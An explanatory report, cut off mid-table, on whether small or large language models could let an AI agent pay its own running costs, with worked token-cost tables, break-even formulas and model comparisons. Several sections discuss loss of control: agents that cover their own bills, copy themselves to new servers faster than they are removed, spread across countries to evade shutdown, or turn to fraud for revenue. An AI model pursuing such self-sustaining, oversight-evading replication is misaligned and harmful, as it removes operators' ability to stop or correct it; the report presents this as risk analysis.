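# Small or large: which AI model could a self-funding agent afford to run?

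## What does it mean for an AI agent to pay its own way?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps with little or no human direction. The model is a trained network that reads and produces text. The agent is that model together with the software that lets it browse websites, run code, send messages or move money. For almost every agent today, a person or company pays for the computing, and the agent stops when they stop paying.

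A self-funding agent is an AI agent whose income covers all its running costs. People have begun to build agents with that aim. Bankless, a cryptocurrency news outlet, describes the Automaton, an open-source template for an agent that monitors its digital wallet, economises when the balance runs low and stops when it reaches zero. Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, recounts buying an article from an agent on iLands, a platform whose agents take commissions. According to the agent's article, a full day of activity costs between a few hundred and a few thousand platform credits, at about a thousand credits to the dollar. If the whole $8 reached the agent's balance, it would have paid for between a few days and a few weeks of activity. However, Bronsdon bought the article out of curiosity about such agents, and purchases made for that reason would not support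 many of them.

### How an agent uses up tokens

Providers usually charge for a model by the token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. An agent works in rounds. In each round, the software sends the model the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, and the model replies with the next action, such as opening a file. The software performs the action and adds the result to the record, so the next round begins with a longer record.

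Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) logged this process in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* for eight models released in 2025, on 500 problems from real software projects. In one run they trace in detail, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked for 31 rounds on a fault in Astropy, a code library for astronomers. It spent round 1 planning. In round 10 it read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the fault. It ran tests in round 23, ran more tests and cleaned up its files in round 28, and summarized the repair in round 31.

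The largest expense is re-reading, because the model reads the whole record again each round. Suppose each round adds 2,000 tokens. After 30 rounds the record holds 60,000 tokens, but the model has read 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 60,000 = 930,000 tokens in total. Providers steeply discount text that the model has already processed, but Bai and colleagues found that re-reading was still the largest part of Sonnet 4.5's bill in every phase of the work. On average, the coding tasks used more than a thousand times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

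The agent can buy access to a model from a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which runs the model on its own machines and can close the agent's account. It can also rent hardware and run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. It then needs nobody's permission to use the model, but it pays for the machine by the hour, even when the machine is idle. Some companies also host open-weight models and sell access by the token, so an agent that loses one seller can look for another. Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model in any of these ways.

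In this report, "small" and "large" are relative terms, and a large model is more capable and more expensive than a small one. The frontier means the most capable models available at a given date. Size is separate from openness, since some open-weight models are very large, and providers also sell small models whose weights they don't release.

### The break-even condition

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the condition for self-funding as an inequality:

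E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

R is the agent's revenue over some period, such as a day or a week, and E[R] is its expected value, the average over many such periods. The right-hand side is the total running cost for the same period. It leaves out the cost of training the model and writing the agent's software, which other people have already paid.

To illustrate each item, suppose an agent does small programming jobs on a freelance site. It starts the day with $50, bids for ten jobs and wins three at $20 each. Two clients accept the work and pay. The third rejects it twice and pays nothing.

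| Item | What it contains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Two accepted jobs | +$40.00 |
| Inference | Tokens for ten bids ($3) and for the two accepted jobs ($12) | −$15.00 |
| Tools | 50 paid calls to outside services, at 3 cents each | −$1.50 |
| Cloud | A small rented server and some storage | −$1.00 |
| Transactions | Fees for moving cryptocurrency | −$0.50 |
| Retries | Tokens for both attempts at the rejected job | −$9.00 |
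| Surplus | | +$13.00 |

The inference line covers the agent's use of its model, including processor rent if the agent runs an open-weight model on rented hardware. Qu and colleagues also mention paid access to language models under tools. To avoid counting the same tokens twice, the table limits the tools line to other services, such as a search engine or a data feed. AgentMarketIndex's *How AI agent services make money* puts the mean list price of such services at about 3 cents a call in early December 2026. The cloud line covers the machine that hosts the agent's own software, which can be modest when the model runs elsewhere. The table includes transaction fees because Qu and colleagues expect the agent to hold and spend cryptocurrency, as it has no legal identity and would struggle to open a bank account.

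Retries are the expense that depends most on the model's quality. Providers charge the same rate for failed work as for good work, and failed attempts tend to use more tokens. Bai and colleagues compared the problems that all eight models solved with those that all eight failed. On the failed problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than half a million extra tokens, while Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about two million extra. They think this is probably because models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task and stop.

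The example also shows how thin the margin can be. If the second client had also refused, revenue would have dropped to $20 and costs would have stayed at $27, because the $6 already spent on that job would have been counted under retries instead of inference. The essay *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* gives a simpler example, in which an agent builds a web page for $40, spends $30 on tokens and keeps $10. If one client in four refused to pay, its average profit would be zero.

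The inequality has no separate term for the cost of finding work. An agent's job-acquisition cost, or F, is what it spends to win one paid job, including the unsuccessful bids. The agent in the table paid $3 for ten bids and won three jobs, so its F was $1. F could be far higher on a crowded site, and the agent owes it whether or not the model can then do the job.

Breaking even on average is also not quite enough to keep an agent running. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a cryptocurrency for agents, models an agent's balance tomorrow as its balance today plus revenue minus operating cost. An agent that cannot pay for tokens cannot act, so it cannot work its way out of debt. If it only breaks even on average, a run of bad days will eventually empty its wallet, so it needs a reserve and some profit to build one.

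Planning around this is hard because agents forecast their own costs badly. Bai and colleagues asked the eight models to estimate their token use before starting a task. The correlation between estimated and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and every model tended to guess too low. An agent that set its prices from its own forecasts would probably undercharge.

### Why it matters which models can break even

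*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control among the risks from malfunctioning AI. Money affects that risk because, at present, an agent reliably stops running when its bills go unpaid. Qu and colleagues describe four stages of independence. In the first, a human sponsor pays for everything. In the second, the agent covers its own costs, but whoever runs its server can still shut it down. In the third, it copies itself to new servers faster than anyone removes the copies. In the fourth, it also rewrites its own methods as conditions change. Every copy has its own bills, so the last two stages still depend on the agent earning enough to cover its costs.

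Such an agent is easy to copy because the files that make it different from other agents are small. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* considers agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, and estimates the size of these files at about 50 kilobytes. The files of a model with 500 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) take up about a terabyte, some twenty million times as much. The agent has to keep paying to use a model but doesn't need to own or move one, so it matters a great deal who can sell it access to a model good enough for it to cover its costs.

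If only frontier models can pay their way, and their developers keep the weights private, every self-funding agent depends on a handful of companies. Those companies see the requests sent to their models and can refuse them. If a cheap open-weight model can pay its way, anyone with a little seed money can start such an agent, and no model provider can cut it off. The developer couldn't take the model back either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the spread of risks is irreversible once a model's weights are released, and that built-in safeguards are relatively easy to remove.

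The agent could still be stopped in other ways. *Personality Self-Replicators* lists three: hosting companies can close the server, financial services can block the payments, and security researchers can exploit flaws in the agent's software. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent could spread across several companies and countries, so central control would make such agents rarer without ruling them out. Even if such agents are possible, how many would survive still depends on their income and expenses, since each move to a new host costs money and interrupts earning.

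Qu and colleagues also answer the objection that agents cannot earn enough, and this answer matters more for small models. They accept that the objection holds for now, but point out that an agent could support itself through one narrow trade or occasional profitable spells, without being good at paid work in general. A model that fails at most jobs might still be dependable at one. However, other agents could enter the same trade just as cheaply. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a scenario in which thousands of agents bid for the same jobs on freelance sites until the margins almost disappear.

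Self-funding is not harmful in itself, and an agent that does honest work for willing clients may be useful to them. But Qu and colleagues worry about an agent that pursues revenue without supervision and finds that fraud or spam pays better.

### Low costs or high earnings

People tend to start from one of two intuitions about which models could pay their own way. The first is that a cheap model needs to earn very little. Qu and colleagues cite a running cost of about $1 an hour for M2.5, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, or $24 a day if it runs nonstop. No programmer in a rich country could live on that, but an agent doesn't pay for rent or food, so it can charge far less than human rivals. It can also afford to fail often if each failure costs only a few cents.

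On the other hand, a more capable model may earn far more per unit of work. Clients pay for finished results, so a program that is 90% right may earn nothing. A better model can take on harder, better-paid jobs and waste less money on failed attempts. Its bids cost more because its tokens are more expensive, but it pays no more than a weak model for tools and transfers if it uses them equally often, and it has larger fees to cover all these costs. If an attempt costs $1 on a small model and $10 on a large one, the difference hardly matters for a job that pays $500, but the large model would lose money on a job that pays $5.

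### Hours of running and hours of work

Comparing earnings per hour requires distinguishing an agent's hour from a person's. An agent-hour is one hour of clock time with one agent running. A human-equivalent hour is the amount of work a skilled person would do in one hour, however long the agent takes. If an agent spends 20 minutes on a job that would take a programmer two hours, it does two human-equivalent hours of work in a third of an agent-hour. At $1 per agent-hour, that work costs about 17 cents per human-equivalent hour. Hardware rent adds up by the agent-hour, while the going rate for a job reflects, at least for now, the time a person would need.

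The usual measure of how demanding a job a model can handle is its time horizon, T. This is the length of task, in human-equivalent hours, at which the model succeeds half the time. The measure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Evaluators time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and run agents on the same tasks. They then fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the human time, and T is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. T measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can keep going, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

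METR (2026) estimates that this figure is usually uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for recent models. Horizons depend on the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. METR's tasks are also tidier than most paid work, with complete instructions and automatic scoring, so a client's two-hour job will often be harder for an agent than a two-hour test task.

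A model that succeeds half the time overall can still be reliable on particular jobs. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that could tell these apart before bidding would earn much more than you would expect from its average success rate. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. A model with a short horizon can therefore still sell many human-equivalent hours if the work comes in short, separate jobs.

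## What does an hour of work cost on a small and on a large model?

Comparing a small model with a large one requires converting token prices into the cost of one human-equivalent hour. That cost depends on the number of rounds the work takes, the tokens added in each round, the provider's token prices and the length of the accumulated record.

Two models released in autumn 2026 show the range of costs. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is a frontier model with private weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in September, is a cheap open-weight model. It is small only by comparison. According to DeepSeek (2026), it has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, which keeps the price low.

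### What providers charge

Providers charge one rate for the text a model reads and another for the text it writes. They can discount re-reading because a cache temporarily stores the calculations for text the model has already read. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) lists Anthropic's rates, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (Franzen, 2026) lists DeepSeek's.

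| Price per million tokens | Fable 5.2 | V4.1 Flash, peak | V4.1 Flash, off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading cached text | $0.20 | $0.006 | $0.003 |
| Reading new text and caching it | $10.00 | $0.30 | $0.15 |
| Writing | $40.00 | $1.20 | $0.60 |

An agent can often wait for the cheaper hours. In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed seven peak hours a day from Monday to Friday, which leaves almost four fifths of the week off-peak.

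### One hour of work, round by round

Suppose a job that would take a skilled person an hour takes an agent 60 rounds. The record starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. Each round adds 2,000 tokens, half written by the model and half returned by its tools. In each round after the first, the model re-reads the cached record and the 2,000 tokens added by the previous round, which are not yet cached.

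| | Tokens | Fable 5.2 | V4.1 Flash, peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-reading | 4,602,000 | $0.92 | $0.028 |
| Reading new text | 138,000 | $1.38 | $0.041 |
| Writing | 60,000 | $2.40 | $0.072 |
| Total | | $4.70 | $0.14 |

The hour costs 7 cents on V4.1 Flash at off-peak rates. On Fable 5.2 it costs 67 times as much as that, and 33 times as much as on V4.1 Flash at peak rates. Both models are far cheaper than a programmer in a rich country.

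The number of rounds is an assumption, and real sessions can cost much more. In *Two Meters*, the programmer paddo (2026) priced ten days of coding sessions at Anthropic's list rates. The average round cost $0.42 on Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June, and $0.26 on its September successor, Fable 5.1. Re-reading the record made up 67% of the Fable 5 bill. At that model's rate of $1 per million cached tokens, this implies that the record averaged about 280,000 tokens, more than three times the average in the example. Sixty such rounds on Fable 5.1 would have cost about $16.

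Longer jobs also cost more per hour, because later rounds re-read a longer record. If an eight-hour job takes 480 rounds, Fable 5.2 re-reads about 239 million tokens and the job costs $77, or $9.60 an hour. On V4.1 Flash at peak rates, the job costs $2.30, or 29 cents an hour. The hourly cost has roughly doubled on both models. By the end of the job, the record holds about 980,000 tokens, close to each model's limit of one million. An agent can shorten the record by replacing old parts with a summary, but the summary may leave out a detail it needs later.

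These figures depend heavily on the cache. If Fable 5.2 read everything at its uncached rate of $8 per million tokens, the one-hour job would cost about $40 instead of $4.70. Anthropic's standard cache lasts five minutes, or an hour for a higher price, so an agent that waits until the next day for a client's answer must pay to process the whole record again. Reprocessing the record as it stands at the end of the example hour would cost $1.40 on Fable 5.2 and about 4 cents on V4.1 Flash.

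### How speed changes the cost of running an agent

The same job takes less than an hour on either model. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports an output speed of 103 tokens a second, and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)* reports 230 for the model's October update. At those speeds, writing 60,000 tokens takes just under ten minutes on Fable 5.2 and a little over four on V4.1 Flash. If the tools need five seconds a round, they add five minutes to each.

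| | Fable 5.2 | V4.1 Flash, peak |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time for one human-equivalent hour | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Human-equivalent hours per agent-hour | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Cost per human-equivalent hour | $4.70 | $0.14 |
| Cost per agent-hour | $19 | $0.90 |

The last figure is close to the $1 an hour that Qu and colleagues cite for MiniMax's M2.5, and it comes to about $22 a day for an agent that runs nonstop. In that day, the agent would do more than 150 human-equivalent hours of work. Few agents could find that much paid work. An agent that buys tokens from a provider spends nothing on inference while it waits for jobs, so its bill depends on how much work it does.

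Speed also varies between sellers of the same open-weight model. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) compared 31 sellers in October 2026. Relace, which had the lowest price for new text, generated only 23 tokens a second, so the example job would take about 48 minutes. With cached tokens at $0.01 per million, the whole job would still have cost more at Relace (11 cents) than at DeepSeek off-peak (7 cents).

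### Why the price per token can mislead

The example assumes that both models need 60 rounds, but a weaker model may need more because it makes more mistakes. Each extra round lengthens the record, so the cost rises faster than the number of rounds. If V4.1 Flash needed 180 rounds, three times as many, its cost at peak rates would rise from 14 to 54 cents, nearly four times as much.

Such differences can reverse the ranking of models with similar token prices. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, both for new text it reads and for text it writes. Yet Franzen reports that on a test of real coding tasks, Opus 5.5 cost $12.82 a task at its highest effort setting, while Fable 5.2 reached nearly the same score for $6.72 at a lower setting. The effort setting controls how much a model writes while it reasons, so each model has a range of hourly costs.

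Extra tokens alone would not make V4.1 Flash as expensive as Fable 5.2. If V4.1 Flash ran 480 rounds, eight times as many as Fable 5.2, it would cost $2.30, about half of Fable 5.2's $4.70, and its record would be almost full.

Weaker models don't always use more tokens. On the index of mixed tests that Artificial Analysis ran until October, V4.1 Flash wrote 210 million tokens. Opus 5.5 scored 58 to V4.1 Flash's 45 but wrote more tokens, 260 million according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. If a model as cheap as V4.1 Flash ends up costing more than a large one, the likely reason is that its work fails rather than that it uses too many tokens.

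### Renting the hardware instead

An agent that runs its own copy of an open-weight model has to rent GPUs, the processors that run most AI models. The weights of V4.1 Flash take up 552 gigabytes even at one byte per parameter, which is too much for one GPU. Yotta Labs (2026), which rents out GPUs, puts the practical minimum at a machine with eight.

Suppose each GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, so the machine costs $20 an hour, and one agent on it runs as fast as in the example above. The cost of the work then depends almost entirely on how busy the machine is.

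| Agents sharing the machine | Time spent working | Human-equivalent hours per rented hour | Cost per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.64 | $31 |
| 1 | 100% | 6.4 | $3.10 |
| 10 | 100% | 64 | $0.31 |
| 50, each writing at half speed | 100% | 219 | $0.09 |

Sharing a GPU helps so much because the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights from memory, and it can use each fetch to produce tokens for many agents at once. A company with thousands of customers can keep its GPUs serving many requests at the same time.

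A lone agent can't do enough work on a rented machine to match DeepSeek's peak price. It would have to do about 142 human-equivalent hours of work in every rented hour, or about 3,400 a day, which is the output of more than 400 people working eight-hour shifts. It could instead rent the machine just when it had a job, but it would then pay for the time needed to load half a terabyte of weights. It could also become a hosting company by selling spare capacity to other agents.

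A smaller model that fits on one GPU would reduce the rent to $2.50 an hour. At the same speed and with constant work, that is 39 cents per human-equivalent hour, still nearly three times what DeepSeek charges at peak for a much larger model. If the agent has work only a tenth of the time, the cost rises to $3.90. The main benefit to a single agent of running its own model is independence, but this is an expensive way to get it. Buying an open-weight model by the token from competing sellers provides much of that independence at a far lower price.

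### Flat-rate subscriptions

Providers also sell subscriptions, with a fixed monthly fee and limits on use. *The 105× Subscription Leverage* (Bob, 2026) is an AI agent's estimate of its own costs. Bob, the agent, ran about 54 sessions a day on a $200 monthly plan and estimated that the same use would cost $21,000 a month at token prices. It finished 113 pieces of work in a month, so each cost $1.77 on the subscription and would have cost an estimated $186 at token prices.

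Bob had no token logs and put the uncertainty at 50% in either direction, but the error may be larger. Bob's estimate of $26 for a full session assumes about 15 rounds, each starting from a context of about 80,000 tokens. Reading 80,000 tokens 15 times would cost $18 at the full rate of the time, but only about $3 with Anthropic's usual cache discount. The true cost ratio could therefore be several times smaller than 105.

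Even a much smaller ratio would make a money-losing agent look profitable. If an agent earns $1,000 a month on a $200 plan but would pay $4,000 for the same tokens without it, its profit depends on a price that the provider can change or withdraw. Subscription limits can also tighten while the fee stays the same. After Anthropic released Fable 5.1, paddo noted, some subscribers reported using up a five-hour allowance in 15 to 20 minutes. The new model wrote more, and the lower price for re-reading text applied only to customers who paid by the token. The token price is a better guide to whether an agent could keep running, particularly if many others tried the same thing.

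### Is an hour of work getting more expensive at the frontier?

The number of rounds in the worked example is an assumption. METR's tests offer a check, because METR knows how long its tasks take people and how many tokens each model used. Two analyses of its data give very different results.

In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the hourly cost of AI models in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He started from a METR chart that plots the time horizon each model reaches against the spending allowed per task. He divided the spending by the time horizon to get an hourly cost, then found the point on each model's curve where that cost was lowest, which he called the sweet spot. The cost at that point ranged from $0.40 an hour for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. The human engineers in the chart cost $120 an hour.

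Beyond the sweet spot, each gain in horizon costs more than the last. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 for two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as a person. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, so that the longest tasks a model could do might not be worth giving it. He warned that METR had only estimated the OpenAI models' prices, based on those of an older, expensive model, and that the true costs might be several times lower.

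*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two possible causes of rising bills. A model may spend more on the same task, or take on larger tasks. Only the first makes an hour of work more expensive. Redwood's fuller reanalysis of METR's data, published in 2026, compares the cost of each successful run with what a person would charge for the same task. For tasks close to a model's time horizon, the typical cost was about 3% of the human cost, and it had not risen from one frontier model to the next. For an engineer charging $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60, in the same range as the $4.70 in the example.

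The methods give different costs because Ord's chart shows a spending limit per task, while the reanalysis uses what the runs cost. GPT-5's successful runs on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, but its measured horizon reached that range only once the limit passed $10. The horizon comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so occasional, expensive successes on very long tasks raise it. Ord's method in effect divides the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of an hour and a half. According to the reanalysis, this overstates the hourly cost of typical successful runs by 9 to 64 times.

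The reanalysis has weaknesses too. It assumes that models read and wrote about the same number of tokens, because METR's data give only the total, but agents read far more than they write. The estimates still seemed reasonable when compared with the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks. The reanalysis also counted only successful runs, which may be cheaper because a model that gets stuck keeps using tokens. Adding the failed runs raised the typical cost for three early reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, but made little difference for most others.

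The reanalysis is the better guide to an agent's average costs, provided the agent also counts its failures. Ord's figures are closer to what an agent must be prepared to risk on a single job near the limit of its ability, which matters when its whole balance is $50. His point about diminishing returns also holds for newer models. Franzen reports that on the coding test mentioned above, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task at its highest effort setting and scored lower than at its second-highest.

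### How quickly the price falls

The price of a given level of ability falls when a provider cuts its rates or when a cheaper model catches up with an older, more expensive one. Both happened in 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable* gives the June price of Fable 5 as $10 per million tokens for reading new text, $1 for reading cached text and $50 for writing. At those rates the example job would have cost $9.30. By November it cost $4.70 on Fable 5.2, a better model, which was about half the price five months earlier.

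That comparison holds the number of tokens fixed, but newer models may use more. In tests that paddo cites, Fable 5.1 at its highest effort wrote 1.7 times as much as Fable 5. The cost per task rose from $3.14 to $3.69, even though Anthropic had cut the price of cached text by three quarters.

DeepSeek's prices have both risen and fallen. In September, the company launched V4.1 Flash and began to retire V4-Pro, a more expensive model that it said the new one outperformed. At off-peak rates, the example job cost 31 cents on V4-Pro and 7 cents on V4.1 Flash. But DeepSeek had raised its prices in August, and before then the job would have cost 13 cents on V4-Pro. The off-peak cost therefore fell by less than half from early summer, and at peak hours the job was no cheaper than before.

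Other Chinese developers also raised prices as their models improved. *Precios API modelos chinos IA 2026* (Blanco, 2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro cost 2.34 times as much as the company's previous flagship and the same as Claude Sonnet 5.5. An agent can't count on the best open-weight model to become cheap, although models as capable as last year's best may.

The reanalysis of METR's data also measures the longest task that a model has at least an even chance of completing when spending is limited to a fraction of what a person would cost. Since 2024, that length has doubled about every three months, whether the limit was a quarter of the human cost or one thirty-second. At that pace, an agent with a constant budget per hour of work could attempt tasks about 16 times as long after a year.

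Prices for open-weight models are also less stable. *OpenRouter price changes* (overfeed.news, 2026) tracked 421 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, for 90 days to mid-November. Open-weight models accounted for 97% of the 732 price changes, and the median change was 21%. An agent that can switch sellers could benefit from these changes, but one that has already quoted a client a fixed price could lose its margin if the model's price rises.

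### How far open-weight models trail

The open-weight model V4.1 Flash beat Claude Opus 5 on some benchmarks when it launched in September, according to Franzen. Anthropic released Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, the same month, so V4.1 Flash was about one generation behind on those tests.

Broader and harder tests show a larger gap. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with most of the weight on questions or answers that developers cannot see. Opus 5.5 led with 58 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet released its weights. The best models that anyone could download, V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 32, while Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 36. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model had been only 3 points behind the leader. The old tests probably overstated the open-weight models' abilities,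 since the models did not get worse between the two versions.

Converting the gap in points into months would require knowing when a frontier model first scored 32 on the same tests. Artificial Analysis has started a separate index to track ability over time on one scale. An agent confined to a single GPU could not run V4.1 Flash, which needs eight. Any model it could run was at least 26 points behind the frontier in the October scores, because no downloadable model of any size scored above 32.

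## When is a higher success rate worth a higher price?

An agent pays for its failed attempts too, so whether a cheap model earns more than an expensive one depends on how much more often the cheap one fails and how much each failure costs.

### Expected earnings from one job

Suppose an agent wins a job and makes one attempt at it. Five quantities determine what it can expect to earn:

- V is the payment if the client accepts the work.
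- p is the success rate, the share of attempts whose result the client would accept and pay for.
- c is the cost of an attempt, including tokens, tools and a share of the server.
- L is what a failure costs beyond the unpaid fee, such as a refund charge, a bad review or a lost account.
- F is the job-acquisition cost.

If the attempt succeeds, the agent keeps V − c − F. If it fails, the agent loses c + L + F. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

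expected earnings = p(V − c − F) − (1 − p)(c + L + F) = pV − c − (1 − p)L − F

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the lowest success rate that breaks even:

p(break-even) = (c + F + L) / (V + L)

The freelance agent described earlier spent $1 to win each of three $20 jobs and $8 a job on everything else. Clients accepted two of the three. The formula gives ⅔ × $20 − $8 − $1 = $4.33 a job, which matches its $13 surplus for the day. To break even, it needed a success rate of 9/20, or 45%. If each failure had also led to a bad review that cost it $10 in later work, it would have needed 63%, and its expected earnings would have dropped to $1 a job.

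Cheap tokens cannot remove this limit. Even if c and F were both zero, the agent would need a success rate above L / (V + L). If a failure costs the agent as much as the fee, a model that is free to run must still succeed more than half the time. A small model that fails often can support the agent only if each failure costs little.

### Amazon's Ergo against Claude Opus 5.5

When two models compete for the same job, F is the same for both and drops out of the comparison. The large model earns more if

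V + L > (extra cost per attempt) / (extra success rate)

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model, on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) tested it on AI SWE, a set of software tasks from its own businesses that it had kept out of the training data. Ergo passed 65.4% of the tasks, at an average of $1.41 and 14.3 minutes each, while Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon says Ergo is about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5 and costs a tenth as much. At those ratios, each Opus attempt would cost about $14.10 and take about 50 minutes.

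| | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 65.4% | 85.3% |
| Cost per attempt | $1.41 | $14.10 |
| Time per attempt | 14 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Cost per success | $2.16 | $16.53 |

The cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, and Ergo's is 7.7 times lower than Opus 5.5's. But for an agent with one attempt per job, the choice also depends on what the extra successes are worth. Opus 5.5 costs $12.69 more per attempt and succeeds 19.9 percentage points more often, so it earns more whenever V + L exceeds $12.69 / 0.199, or about $64, which is 4.5 times the cost of an Opus 5.5 attempt.

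The next table shows expected earnings per job when F is $1.

| Payment (V) | Loss from a failure (L) | Ergo | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $0 | $4.13 | −$6.57 |
| $50 | $0 | $30.29 | $27.55 |
| $50 | $25 | $21.64 | $23.88 |
| $200 | $0 | $128.39 | $155.50 |

Ord's chart priced human engineers at $120 an hour, so $64 buys about half an hour of their work. A task that runs for 50 minutes on Opus 5.5 would probably take a person longer than half an hour, so at human rates the large model would usually be the better choice. However, agents can charge less than people do. If a failed job loses only the fee, an agent on Ergo breaks even at $3.69 a job and one on Opus 5.5 at $17.70. If competition pushed the fee down to $15, only the agent on Ergo could still make money.

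The $64 figure is specific to this test, which Amazon designed and ran itself. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Amazon reports 74.2% for Ergo and 71.3% for Opus 5.5, which would leave no reason to pay more for Opus. The large model's advantage seems to grow on longer tasks. On Amazon's own Ultra Long Horizon test, Ergo scored 20.5% and Opus scored 60.1%. If Opus still cost ten times as much there, an agent would earn more with Opus once V + L exceeded just 2.3 times the cost of an Opus attempt.

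The cost ratio also varies. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the developer Adam Bien describes running Ergo and Opus 5.5 once each on an agent that turns a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Both took about 3.7 minutes. Opus cost $1.04 and Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, so Opus was three to five times as expensive, rather than ten. Opus returned 32 verified links to Ergo's 20, followed the requested format more closely and asked before including a personal detail about the guest. Bien thought these differences were worth the higher price.

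### What cost per success leaves out

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's cost per success on a problem, which it calls the cost-of-pass, as C/R, where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability of a correct answer. If attempts are independent, a model needs an average of 1/R attempts to get its first correct answer, so one that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four on average.

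Erol and colleagues applied the measure to ten models from 2024 and early 2025, with a human expert as the alternative when no model was cheaper. The cheapest models did best on two-digit addition, where nearly every model was accurate. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, did best on competition mathematics despite their higher prices. The choice of model therefore depended on the task, even without considering what a seller might earn.

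Cost-of-pass suits a buyer who can keep trying until an answer is right, but a seller faces costs that C/R leaves out. Erol and colleagues acknowledge several omissions, including losses from failed attempts, the cost of checking, waiting time and variation around the average. They also show that the measure can be badly misleading. When they told Llama 3.1 8B, a very cheap model, to guess at random on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, its cost per correct answer was about $0.0002. The best genuine result was $8.07, for OpenAI's o1 with a human expert as backup.

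An agent could not support itself by selling those guesses. With four options, a guesser is right a quarter of the time, so it expects to earn at most V/4 − 3L/4. It loses money if a wrong answer costs it more than a third of the fee. Erol and colleagues recommend adding a penalty for failures, and one of their checks shows its effect. When they replaced American experts' pay with lower Indian rates, the results shifted slightly towards the cheap models. They attribute this to the expert's fee acting as the penalty for a model's failure.

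Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, object to assuming that attempts are independent, because a model that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. Four attempts at one question may produce four wrong answers. The assumption is reasonable only if the model tries a new question each time. For a seller, that means finding a new client and paying F again after each failure, which raises the cost per success from c/p to (c + F)/p. If F is $20, the cost per success is $33 for Ergo and $40 for Opus 5.5, so Ergo loses most of its advantage.

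Zellinger and Thomson assign a price to each error and add it to the cost of running the model, rather than dividing cost by accuracy. For a seller who gets one attempt, that price is the forfeited fee plus the additional loss, or V + L. They compared reasoning models with cheaper models on the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems. The reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question, but were the better choice once an error cost more than 1 cent, according to the paper's summary, or 20 cents, according to its detailed results. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that people automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available.

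That advice assumes that running the model costs almost nothing compared with a mistake. Even the reasoning models they tested cost no more than about 10 cents a question. An attempt by Opus 5.5 on Amazon's tasks costs over a hundred times as much, which is why the threshold there is $64 instead of a few cents. The advice still holds for agents with well-paid jobs, but not for those that rely on $10 jobs.

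### Jobs, money or time

An agent should compare models by earnings per job only if it is short of jobs. If it has more jobs than it can afford to attempt, it should compare earnings per dollar spent, and if it is short of time, it should compare earnings per hour. Suppose each job pays $100, F is $1 and a failure costs nothing beyond the fee.

| What is scarce | Measure | Ergo | Opus 5.5 | Higher earnings |
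|---|---|---|---|---|
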